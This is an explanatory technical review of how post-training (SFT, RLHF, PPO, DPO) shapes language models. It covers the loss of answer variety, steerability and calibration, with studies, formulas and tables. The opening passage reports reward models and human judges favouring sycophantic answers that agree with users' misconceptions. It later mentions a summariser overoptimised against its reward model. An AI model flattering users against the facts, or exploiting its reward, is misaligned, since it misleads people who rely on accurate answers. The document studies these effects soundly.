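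They then tested the reward model for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. When a user stated one, the reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer, which agreed with the user, above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison is not quite fair, since the bare correction didn't explain the mistake. A correction that did explain it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges also sometimes chose the sycophantic answer, and did so more often when the misconception was harder to spot.

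The problem therefore starts in the human data, because annotators who cannot check a claim will reward the answer that sounds right to them. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have the same problem, and optimisation can then make it worse. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy in the model before reinforcement learning began, so PPO is not the only cause. Further training increased some forms of sycophancy but not others.

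### Typical wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference data is biased towards familiar text. Psychological research suggests that people like text more when it is familiar and easy to process. The researchers looked for this effect in 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators rate correctness and helpfulness separately. They measured each answer's typicality by its per-token probability under a base model, and estimated how much typicality added to the helpfulness rating. The weight on typicality was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

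To see what such a bias does to the target, write the reward as true quality plus a typicality term:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Putting this into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

When several answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on their original probabilities and the exponent. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and an answer that was 2.5 times as probable as another becomes 6.25 times as probable. Without the bias, the ratio would stay at 2.5. This happens even if the reward model makes no errors, because a perfect prediction of biased votes contains the same bias term. On this account, the effect comes from bias in the human data, and β determines how much that bias changes the model.

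The measured weights do not show how strong the effect is in practice. *Verbalized Sampling* estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The exponent is then about 1.06 at β = 0.1, which barely sharpens the distribution, and 6.7 at β = 0.001. Also, even when answers are matched on correctness, typical ones may be clearer or better organised, which may explain part of the measured preference.

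Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment offers a partial check. Both model families wrote more predictably after post-training. Measured by a base model from the other family, surprisal per token fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2's stories and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr's. Nearly all of that change came with SFT, before any training on preferences. Post-training hardly increased the models' preference for predictable writing when they judged which story was better. The estimated shift was less than one percentage point for every model, although the data allow for a shift of up to about five points on the most unequal pairs. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested language models as judges, not reward models fitted to comparisons, so human data may still contain the bias that Zhang and colleagues describe. But in these two families, imitating demonstrations accounts for most of the increase in predictability, so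 a preference for typical text learned from comparisons could explain little of it.

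## What happens to the variety of answers

A model's output can narrow because β is small, because the reward model slightly prefers some answers, or because the model was trained to imitate a narrow set of demonstrations. In the best-known early report of lost variety, the behaviour attributed to reward training came from a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned by imitation.

### How "mode collapse" reached language models

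*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described how little the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 varied. Given the prompt "Are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that there was no one answer to the question, and many of its tokens had a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the older model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42.

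Raising the sampling temperature above 1, which flattens the token probabilities, did not bring the variety back. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they became incoherent rather than usefully varied. Rewriting part of an answer by hand often had no lasting effect either, because the model soon returned to the same closing sentence.

The post took the name "mode collapse" from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator that can end up producing only a few kinds of picture. Writers have since used the term more broadly. For example, *Generative AI mode collapse* applies it to any loss of creativity or diversity after RLHF or instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and answers). "Diversity collapse" is a plainer name for a large drop in the variety of a model's answers, and it doesn't imply that only one peak of the distribution remains.

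The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF", a claim its author withdrew in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to OpenAI's description, relayed in a comment on the update, the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and adds that OpenAI trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model. The standard example of collapse under RLHF therefore came from a model trained with a likelihood loss.

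Even after the correction, reward training remains a possible cause of narrow answers. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, said that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, a model trained to imitate their samples could have copied a narrowness that reward maximisation had produced. The correction also keeps an example from OpenAI's summarisation research, in which a model overoptimised against a reward model wrote its summaries to one template, with odd misspellings.

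*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a later post from Conjecture, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003. The strong preference for 97 did not appear. When the request for a number was worded differently, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models, and across four prompts no model was consistently the most varied. Commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came from the base model code-davinci-002, not from davinci, and the post then made code-davinci-002 its main comparison. The 2022 comparison with davinci therefore mixed a difference in pretraining with the effect of fine-tuning.

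One commenter objected that the entropy of a single token is a poor measure of variety. A model can phrase its stories in many ways and still end every one with a wedding party. The same commenter had found text-davinci-003 far less flexible than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry. Neither a handful of prompts nor models whose training data OpenAI had not released could settle the matter.

### A controlled comparison of SFT and PPO

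The closest controlled test of PPO comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons to train the reward model. PPO started from the SFT model, with β set to 0.05. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

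To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are. They scored each set of summaries in three ways:

- **Wording:** the number of distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length.
- **Meaning:** one minus the average similarity between summaries, after a separate network has turned each summary into a vector.
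- **Logic:** a score that rises when sentences from different summaries contradict each other and falls when one implies the other.

They applied these measures both to the 16 summaries of one post and to a set containing one summary of each post. A low score for a single post means the model keeps writing the same summary. A low score across posts means its summaries resemble each other even when the posts differ.

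The PPO model's summaries of a single post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but their logical variety did not differ meaningfully. Across posts, PPO lowered variety only slightly. Kirk and colleagues still regard this drop as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the input.

They ran a similar experiment on OPT, an older family of Meta models, with five sizes and three ways of splitting the data. These are the average scores for the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters:

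| Measure | SFT, one post | PPO, one post | SFT, across posts | PPO, across posts | Best-of-64, across posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, for variety of wording, so the PPO model was writing nearly the same summary every time. Its score for logical variety also fell, because near-copies imply each other. So although logical variety was unaffected in LLaMA, that is not a general rule.

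Across posts, the largest OPT model lost no variety under PPO. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, did lose some, scoring 0.63 for variety of meaning after PPO and 0.73 after SFT. The evidence that PPO makes a model repeat itself for one prompt is thus much stronger than the evidence that it makes answers to different prompts alike.

Both experiments concern short summaries. When Kirk and colleagues tried the same measures on models trained to follow instructions, they found no meaningful differences. They suspect the measures work poorly on longer text. PPO models also tend to write longer answers, which complicates the comparison.

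### Selection, optimisation and the penalty

Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as PPO but does not change the language model's parameters. In the LLaMA experiment, its summaries were at least as varied across posts, in both wording and meaning, as the SFT model's. If the reward model simply preferred one style of summary, best-of-16 should have lost variety too. Kirk and colleagues infer that using a reward model cannot by itself explain the drop under PPO, so the optimisation is the likelier cause.

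The inference is reasonable, but it rests on the smaller of the two effects. The variety of best-of-16's answers was measured only across posts, where PPO had lost little, and not for single posts, where PPO had lost a great deal. Best-of-16 is also a mild form of optimisation, because its KL divergence from the SFT model is at most about 1.8 nats, while PPO has no such limit. About 64% of best-of-16's answers come from the top sixteenth of the SFT model's answers by reward, which can still contain many different summaries. A PPO run that moved no further from the SFT model might have kept just as much variety. In the OPT experiment, best-of-64 was slightly less varied across posts than SFT at every model size on most measures.

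A second result fits the theory less well. Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA with penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Larger penalties reduced variety among the summaries of a single post, and the summaries generally got worse too. The researchers had expected that a larger penalty might preserve variety but lower quality.

In theory, the target distribution approaches the SFT model as β grows, and the SFT model gave far more varied answers than the PPO model. The target's variety may not change steadily with β, as the example with four answers showed. But if a model trained with a strong penalty gives much less varied answers than its reference model, it has probably not come close to its target. One possible reason is that a large β multiplies the sampling noise in the per-token penalty, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Developers who raise β to protect variety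 therefore need to check whether it works.

### Better answers to unfamiliar inputs

The loss of variety came with better answers. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's output with a reference answer. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the model's output most often for best-of-16, followed by PPO and then SFT. The order was the same on news articles, which the training data did not include. All three methods did worse on news, by similar amounts.

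For instruction following, they used LLaMA 7B models from AlpacaFarm, a public project that had trained one version with SFT and another with PPO. Here PPO did best, ahead of best-of-16 and SFT. The models faced three sets of instructions:

- **Familiar instructions:** new examples written by the same procedure as the training set.
- **A moderate shift:** AlpacaEval, a collection drawn from other datasets. All three methods lost about the same amount against the reference answers. In direct comparisons with SFT, PPO and best-of-16 each gained about 3.5 percentage points over their results on familiar instructions.
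- **A larger shift:** requests that chain several steps together, such as sorting a list of emotions into two categories and then explaining the choice. PPO's win rate fell much less than that of SFT.

PPO's clearest advantage in generalisation comes from a single test set, the one least like the training data. Results were mixed on smaller shifts from the training data, although PPO still gave better answers in absolute terms.

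To check GPT-4's judgments, people rated a small sample of the summaries, 25 inputs for each test set, and agreed with GPT-4 on 69% to 74% of individual comparisons. On the news articles, GPT-4 chose the PPO summary over the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary only 8% of the time, while the human raters chose each of them 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the result, but part of PPO's advantage on news may come from using GPT-4 as the judge.

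### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

A comparison between SFT and PPO leaves out any variety the model lost between the base model and SFT. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at every stage. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. All 13 models in the study have about 7 billion parameters. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning before measuring variety.

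The Olmo developers trained three lines of models from one base model. For the Think line, SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line began with the Think model after SFT and continued with about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

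The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed more variety than any other stage in both lines that used it. The Instruct line started from the already narrow Think model, and further SFT on more varied data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The Instruct figure for SFT includes this recovery. Likelihood training can therefore widen a distribution as well as narrow it. This fits the earlier finding by Skobelev and colleagues that fine-tuning on human answers moves a model's variety towards the human level from either side.

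DPO reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct line and by 4 in the Think line. The two lines used similar DPO recipes with somewhat different data, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the starting point, since the Think model already had little variety before DPO. The measured effect of a training method therefore depends on the stages that came before it.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that PPO in RLHF preserves variety, because the Olmo recipe uses a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. It has no learned reward model that could score one answer slightly above another equally good one. The RL-Zero models also improved little on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge model preferred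 their stories to the base model's only half the time. Some of their variety may have survived because training had changed them so little.

The loss of variety also depends on the reward and the task. RL-Zero models kept 99% of the base model's variety when rewarded for following formatting instructions, and 88% when rewarded for writing code that passed its tests. In the Instruct line, the final reinforcement-learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, compared with an average of only 5% across all tasks.

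On story prompts, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained models wrote similar stories in many different words, so anyone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing. They made the Think models answer directly by supplying an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by up to 32% on the harder tasks, and the variety of final answers did not recover. The narrowing therefore comes from what the models learned rather than from the format of their output.

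### Variety that was only error

Losing variety doesn't harm users when the lost answers were wrong. Suppose a base model gets a problem right in eight of sixteen attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the other eight. A model that is always right will look less varied even if it can solve the problem in just as many ways.

For the six tasks with automatic checks, Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring variety among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. The part of the drop that also appears among correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest comes from the model making fewer errors.

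| Task | Real narrowing | Disappearance of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable formats (IFEval) | 83% | 17% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 36–43% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | under 10% | over 90% |

On HumanEval, then, almost all of the apparent collapse in variety came from improved accuracy. Accuracy can't explain a loss of variety in stories or answers to contested questions, because most of those answers can't be marked wrong. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the Think line lost 78% of the base model's variety at SFT. The measure shows that the answers became more alike, but not which opinions disappeared.

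Because correct answers become less varied, users gain less from sampling repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24%, but the Think model's by only 0.4%. Even so, the base model remained less accurate than the Think model was on its first attempt. On HumanEval, however, the Think model solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

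When a question has one right answer, most users want the model to give it every time. If a model's evidence makes a claim 80% likely, a good assistant should say "probably" every time, not "yes" four times out of five. But when users ask for a random number or ten story ideas, the quality of the response depends partly on variety. Ordinary RLHF cannot reward variety across separate conversations, because the reward model scores one answer at a time.

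### When asking for another view stops working

A narrow default does little harm if users can get something else by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether they still can. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model keeps expressing one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, from a loss of steerability, in which it stops adopting another perspective even when explicitly told to.

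Each of their questions describes an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained each model towards one side and then measured its choices on unseen questions. They covered six differences with a separate run for each side, so each combination of model and method had twelve runs. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, RLHF on Llama-3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

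All three methods produced default collapse. Under SFT, models chose the trained side on nearly every new question after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The collapse follows from the loss, since every demonstration took the same side and a model that matched its data would always take that side too.

The loss of steerability is less obvious. At first, the models followed instructions to take either side, but as training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt told them to choose the other. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this worse after the same number of training steps. The effect extended to questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had kept out of training. It also appeared in answers the models wrote in their own words, but later, and some models could still argue for the other side in prose after they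 had stopped picking it from a list.

To find out why, the researchers asked the models which of two answers expressed a given view. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed this test. On a smaller group of questions, they identified the right answer but did not choose it when told to. Further fine-tuning on the identification task alone restored much of the steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. Developers may therefore be able to keep a preferred default without losing the alternatives.

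These experiments used a deliberately one-sided training signal, and no commercial assistant learns from such uniform data. Their version of RLHF also differed from the usual one. Each question had only two permitted answers, so the training code could compute the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly instead of sampling. The collapse therefore happened without the sampling noise of ordinary PPO. Reward maximisation wasn't necessary either, since SFT on one-sided answers had the same effect.

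Dierking and colleagues also propose building variety into the objective. Developers specify how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises the usual penalised reward while keeping the model's answers close to those shares. In theory, this changes the balance between perspectives but leaves the distribution of answers within each perspective the same as under ordinary RLHF. In their tests, a version with PPO-style updates increased reward on one cultural difference while moving the mix of views on another towards the chosen shares.

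### How much the reward objective explains

Studies that track variety through post-training disagree about which stage reduces it. Karouzos and colleagues cite O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), who attribute the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, as well as other work that attributes sameness in stories to DPO and sameness in reasoning to SFT. Much of this disagreement could come from what the models learned before the stage being studied.

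Kirk and colleagues' SFT model was trained on summaries written by many different people, and its outputs were still highly varied when PPO began, so PPO had a lot of variety to remove. The Think line of Olmo 3 was trained on the outputs of two models, and little variety was left for the later stages to remove. GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment, in which reinforcement learning barely changed the number of distinct answers, also started from a model that had already been post-trained.

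The table of stages allows a rough estimate of how much of Olmo 3's narrowing came from DPO and reinforcement learning. The two stages can fairly be counted together because DPO has the same ideal solution as penalised reward maximisation. They account for 28 of the 66 points lost in the Instruct line, and for none of the net loss in the Think line, where their effects cancel out. Most of the narrowing in these models therefore happened under the same kind of loss as pretraining, applied to narrower data.

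This estimate may still understate the influence of rewards. DeepSeek-R1, one of the Think line's two teachers, had itself been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and the Instruct data included answers from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Fine-tuning on such answers with a likelihood loss reproduces whatever narrowness the teachers had, and measurements of the student's training stages attribute all of that narrowness to SFT. Text-davinci-002 may similarly have inherited some of its habits from the models that wrote its training samples.

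In the cleanest test of PPO itself, the reward stage clearly caused a large loss of variety for single prompts. It is less certain how much of that loss the objective required. With β at 0.05, the target could plausibly be narrow if the reward model's scores for different summaries are far apart. But the target cannot easily explain why variety fell further as the penalty grew, so at least part of the loss probably came from how PPO approached its target. A stronger test would compare PPO with best-of-n on single prompts, at the same KL divergence from an SFT model trained on human-written answers.

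## Calibration and next-token prediction after fine-tuning

When a pretrained model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, it estimates how often "yes" comes next in such contexts. After reward training, the 70% is how often the policy outputs "yes". A policy may give the same answer almost every time even if that answer is only somewhat more likely than the others to earn a reward. The loss of variety therefore also affects calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often its answers are right.

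### A 70% estimate under the two objectives

Suppose a model is given many yes-or-no questions that it cannot tell apart, and "yes" is correct for 70% of them. Likelihood training on these questions and their correct answers teaches the model to answer "yes" 70% of the time, because log loss is a proper scoring rule.

Now suppose that developers take this model as the reference model and give the policy a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Yes" earns 0.7 on average and "no" earns 0.3. With β = 0.1, the formula for the target distribution gives

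π*(yes) / π*(no) = (0.7 / 0.3) · exp[(0.7 − 0.3) / 0.1] ≈ 127

so the policy says "yes" 99.2% of the time. Its answers improve. A sampled answer used to be right 58% of the time and is now right almost 70% of the time, because the policy has stopped saying "no" to three questions in ten. But anyone who took the output probability for confidence would expect 99% of the "yes" answers to be right.

| Chance that "yes" is correct | After likelihood training | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
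|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99.996% |

The output probability still rises with the underlying chance, so someone who knew β and could read the exact probabilities could recover the original estimate, but a user who sees only sampled answers could not. Without a penalty, every estimate above 50% leads to "yes" with certainty, so even the exact probabilities would not be enough to recover it. The network might still represent the difference between 60% and 90% internally, but the reward no longer reinforces that distinction.

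### Multiple-choice tests and temperature

Researchers can read a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question from a single token, the letter of the answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this method for a quick test of a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the token scores by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem across several evaluations.

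The formula for the target shows how one number can undo so much. If p is the chance that "yes" is correct, the log-odds of "yes" in the target are

log [p / (1 − p)] + (2p − 1)/β

For p near 50%, this is about 1 + 1/(2β) times the original log-odds. Temperature divides log-odds by a constant, so setting it to 1 + 1/(2β) almost restores the original estimate. When β is 1/3, that temperature is 2.5. The target then turns an estimate of 70% into 89% and one of 90% into 99%, and the temperature brings them back to 69% and 86%, so the correction is less accurate towards the extremes. The model that Kadavath and colleagues tested had learned from preferences, not from a correctness reward, so this calculation shows only how their result could arise. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can repair.

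OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known plots of this effect, which show that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. The plots don't include a version of the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so they can't isolate the effect of RLHF, though later papers often cite them as evidence against it.

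Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, replaced the single temperature with one predicted for each token. They fitted the predictor on an ordinary SFT dataset after RLHF. On three benchmarks, calibration was 10% to 50% better than with earlier correction methods. A positive temperature never changes which token ranks first, so these methods can correct overconfidence but not a wrong ranking.

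### Calibration over meanings

The probability of a single token is a poor measure of a model's confidence when the answer is a sentence. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so the probability of either string alone understates the model's confidence in that answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and defined confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. A model is calibrated in this sense if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where 70% of its samples agree, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time.

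Pretraining never directly rewards calibration over meanings, but Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why it appears. Suppose that on certain questions, 70% of a model's samples give the same answer in various phrasings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by about 0.023 nats per question by reducing the probability of every phrasing of that answer until they add up to 60%. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds such improvements whenever they are easy to learn.

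To make the adjustment, a model has to predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". That is plausible for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation, where the answer emerges only at the end. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers. The original models were well calibrated where the add-ons predicted well. When the models reasoned step by step, the add-ons predicted poorly and the models were poorly calibrated.

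Their main experiment consisted of more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, usually because they were overconfident. But base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, so reasoning can harm calibration even without reward training. On school problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, even when it appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

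Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of post-trained models to reinforcement learning, but their evidence is less specific because the models in their main experiment had been trained with various mixtures of methods. One comparison used the base model Mistral 7B, a version fine-tuned with SFT, and that SFT version further trained with DPO. The DPO model was markedly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This supports the distinction between likelihood losses and preference objectives, and it also shows that a model can lose calibration without PPO or any other reinforcement learning.

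### Confidence in words

A model's written statements of confidence are generated text, and they need not agree with the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in ChatGPT and GPT-4 and found that the stated probabilities were better calibrated in both models, even after temperature scaling. Training had apparently sharpened the distribution over answers more than it had changed how the models described their certainty.

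Reward training can also affect wording directly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the average scores that a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave to different expressions of certainty. Plain statements scored 4.0, statements with words that strengthen a claim 0.8, and hedged statements −1.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged statements implies a prediction that people would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Because strengthened statements also scored well below plain ones, this reward model penalised hedging more than it rewarded emphasis. The language models tested still used strengthening words more often than hedges when the sampling temperature was raised.

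Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the same bias in numerical confidence. They took pairs of answers from a reward-model benchmark and added a random confidence score to each, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad.

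Leng and colleagues conclude that PPO worsens the calibration of stated confidence, but their results are mixed. They measured expected calibration error by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Across six datasets, each tested with direct and step-by-step answers, Llama3-8B had a lower error after plain PPO than its SFT model did in nine of twelve cases. For Mistral-7B, most differences were below 0.02.

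Accuracy explains much of this. On GSM8K with step-by-step answers, PPO raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Both calibration errors are close to the share of wrong answers, as expected for a model that assigns near-certainty to every answer. The SFT model was already overconfident on this task, and after PPO it was still overconfident but more often correct. A lower calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to lower its confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

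### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to PPO. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on answers that people chose and low stated confidence on answers they rejected. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains another point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states zero confidence. For an answer one point below average, the gain and loss are reversed.

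PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced overconfidence. When Llama3-8B answered directly on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, calibration error was 0.173 after plain PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 78%, and scores for general conversation barely changed. But the confidence scores were hardly better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. After both plain PPO and PPO-C, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from lowering confidence overall.

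The PPO-C formula itself gives no incentive to state intermediate confidence. It is linear in s, like the linear score in the first section, so the best policy states full confidence whenever the expected score is above average and zero confidence whenever it is below. To make 70% the best confidence to state, a reward has to include a proper scoring rule.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

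R = c − (q − c)²

For an answer that is correct with probability p and given with stated confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². When q equals p, the last term is zero and the expected reward is p². The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. In the yes-or-no example, "yes, 70%" earns 0.49 on average, "yes, 100%" earns 0.40 and "no, 30%" earns 0.09. The policy still outputs "yes" every time, so the 70% can't be recovered from the frequency of its answers, but it does appear in their text.

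Other scoring rules can favor deliberately wrong answers. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns at most −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. Damani and colleagues show that any proper scoring rule avoids this problem if it is bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with a version of GRPO and no KL penalty. The training questions came from HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would not always have enough information to answer. They also tested the models on six other datasets.

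| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Base models are usually calibrated over meanings, but this one's stated confidence was already poor, so pretraining does not guarantee both kinds of calibration. With the correctness reward, calibration error equals the share of wrong answers in both settings. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities still contained useful information, although they were far too high. A correct answer had a higher average token probability than a wrong one 72% of the time. In a second experiment, on mathematics,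 the figure was only 52%, so this information does not always survive.

Damani and colleagues also added a prompt asking the model to analyse its uncertainty, so they tested the new reward and the prompt separately. Giving the prompt to the model trained for correctness lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so the reward accounts for most of the gain. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks remained mediocre, with an average error of 0.21.

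A different reward can restore the calibration of the answer probabilities themselves. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the policy samples one option a and receives c_a − π_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is right and π_a is the probability the policy gave it. Under REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, the average update is

Σ π_a (c_a − π_a) ∇ log π_a = Σ (c_a − π_a) ∇π_a = −½ ∇ Σ (π_a − c_a)²

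which is half a gradient step on the Brier score. In the yes-or-no example, "yes" earns 0.7 − π(yes) on average and "no" earns 0.3 − π(no). Both are zero at 70/30, so training settles where likelihood training would. The samples still come from the model and the update is still a policy gradient, but the policy keeps its 70/30 split because the reward is different. *Narrow Decision Models* adds that where the correct option is known, a direct scoring-rule loss reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling.

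Researchers have applied the same principle to other kinds of output. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a model to forecast events using only the negative Brier score as the reward, which is enough because the answer is itself a probability. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a proper scoring rule to the forecasts a reader makes after reading the model's text. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends calibration rewards to models that give several answers, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence stated during the reasoning as well as at the end.

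### Predicting text that the model did not write

The target distribution also determines how well a fine-tuned model predicts other people's text. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives the loss on a text y:

−log π*(y) = −log π_ref(y) + [β log Z − r(y)] / β

Fine-tuning lowers a text's probability if its reward is below β log Z. In the four-answer example, that threshold is 0.65 at β = 1, so only answer A, with a reward of 0, loses probability. At β = 0.2 the threshold is 1.41, and B and C lose probability too, although their reward is above average. The average loss on text from the reference model rises by 0.20 nats at β = 1 and by 4.80 at β = 0.2. Stronger optimisation makes a model worse at predicting even fairly good answers, because it moves probability to the few that score best.

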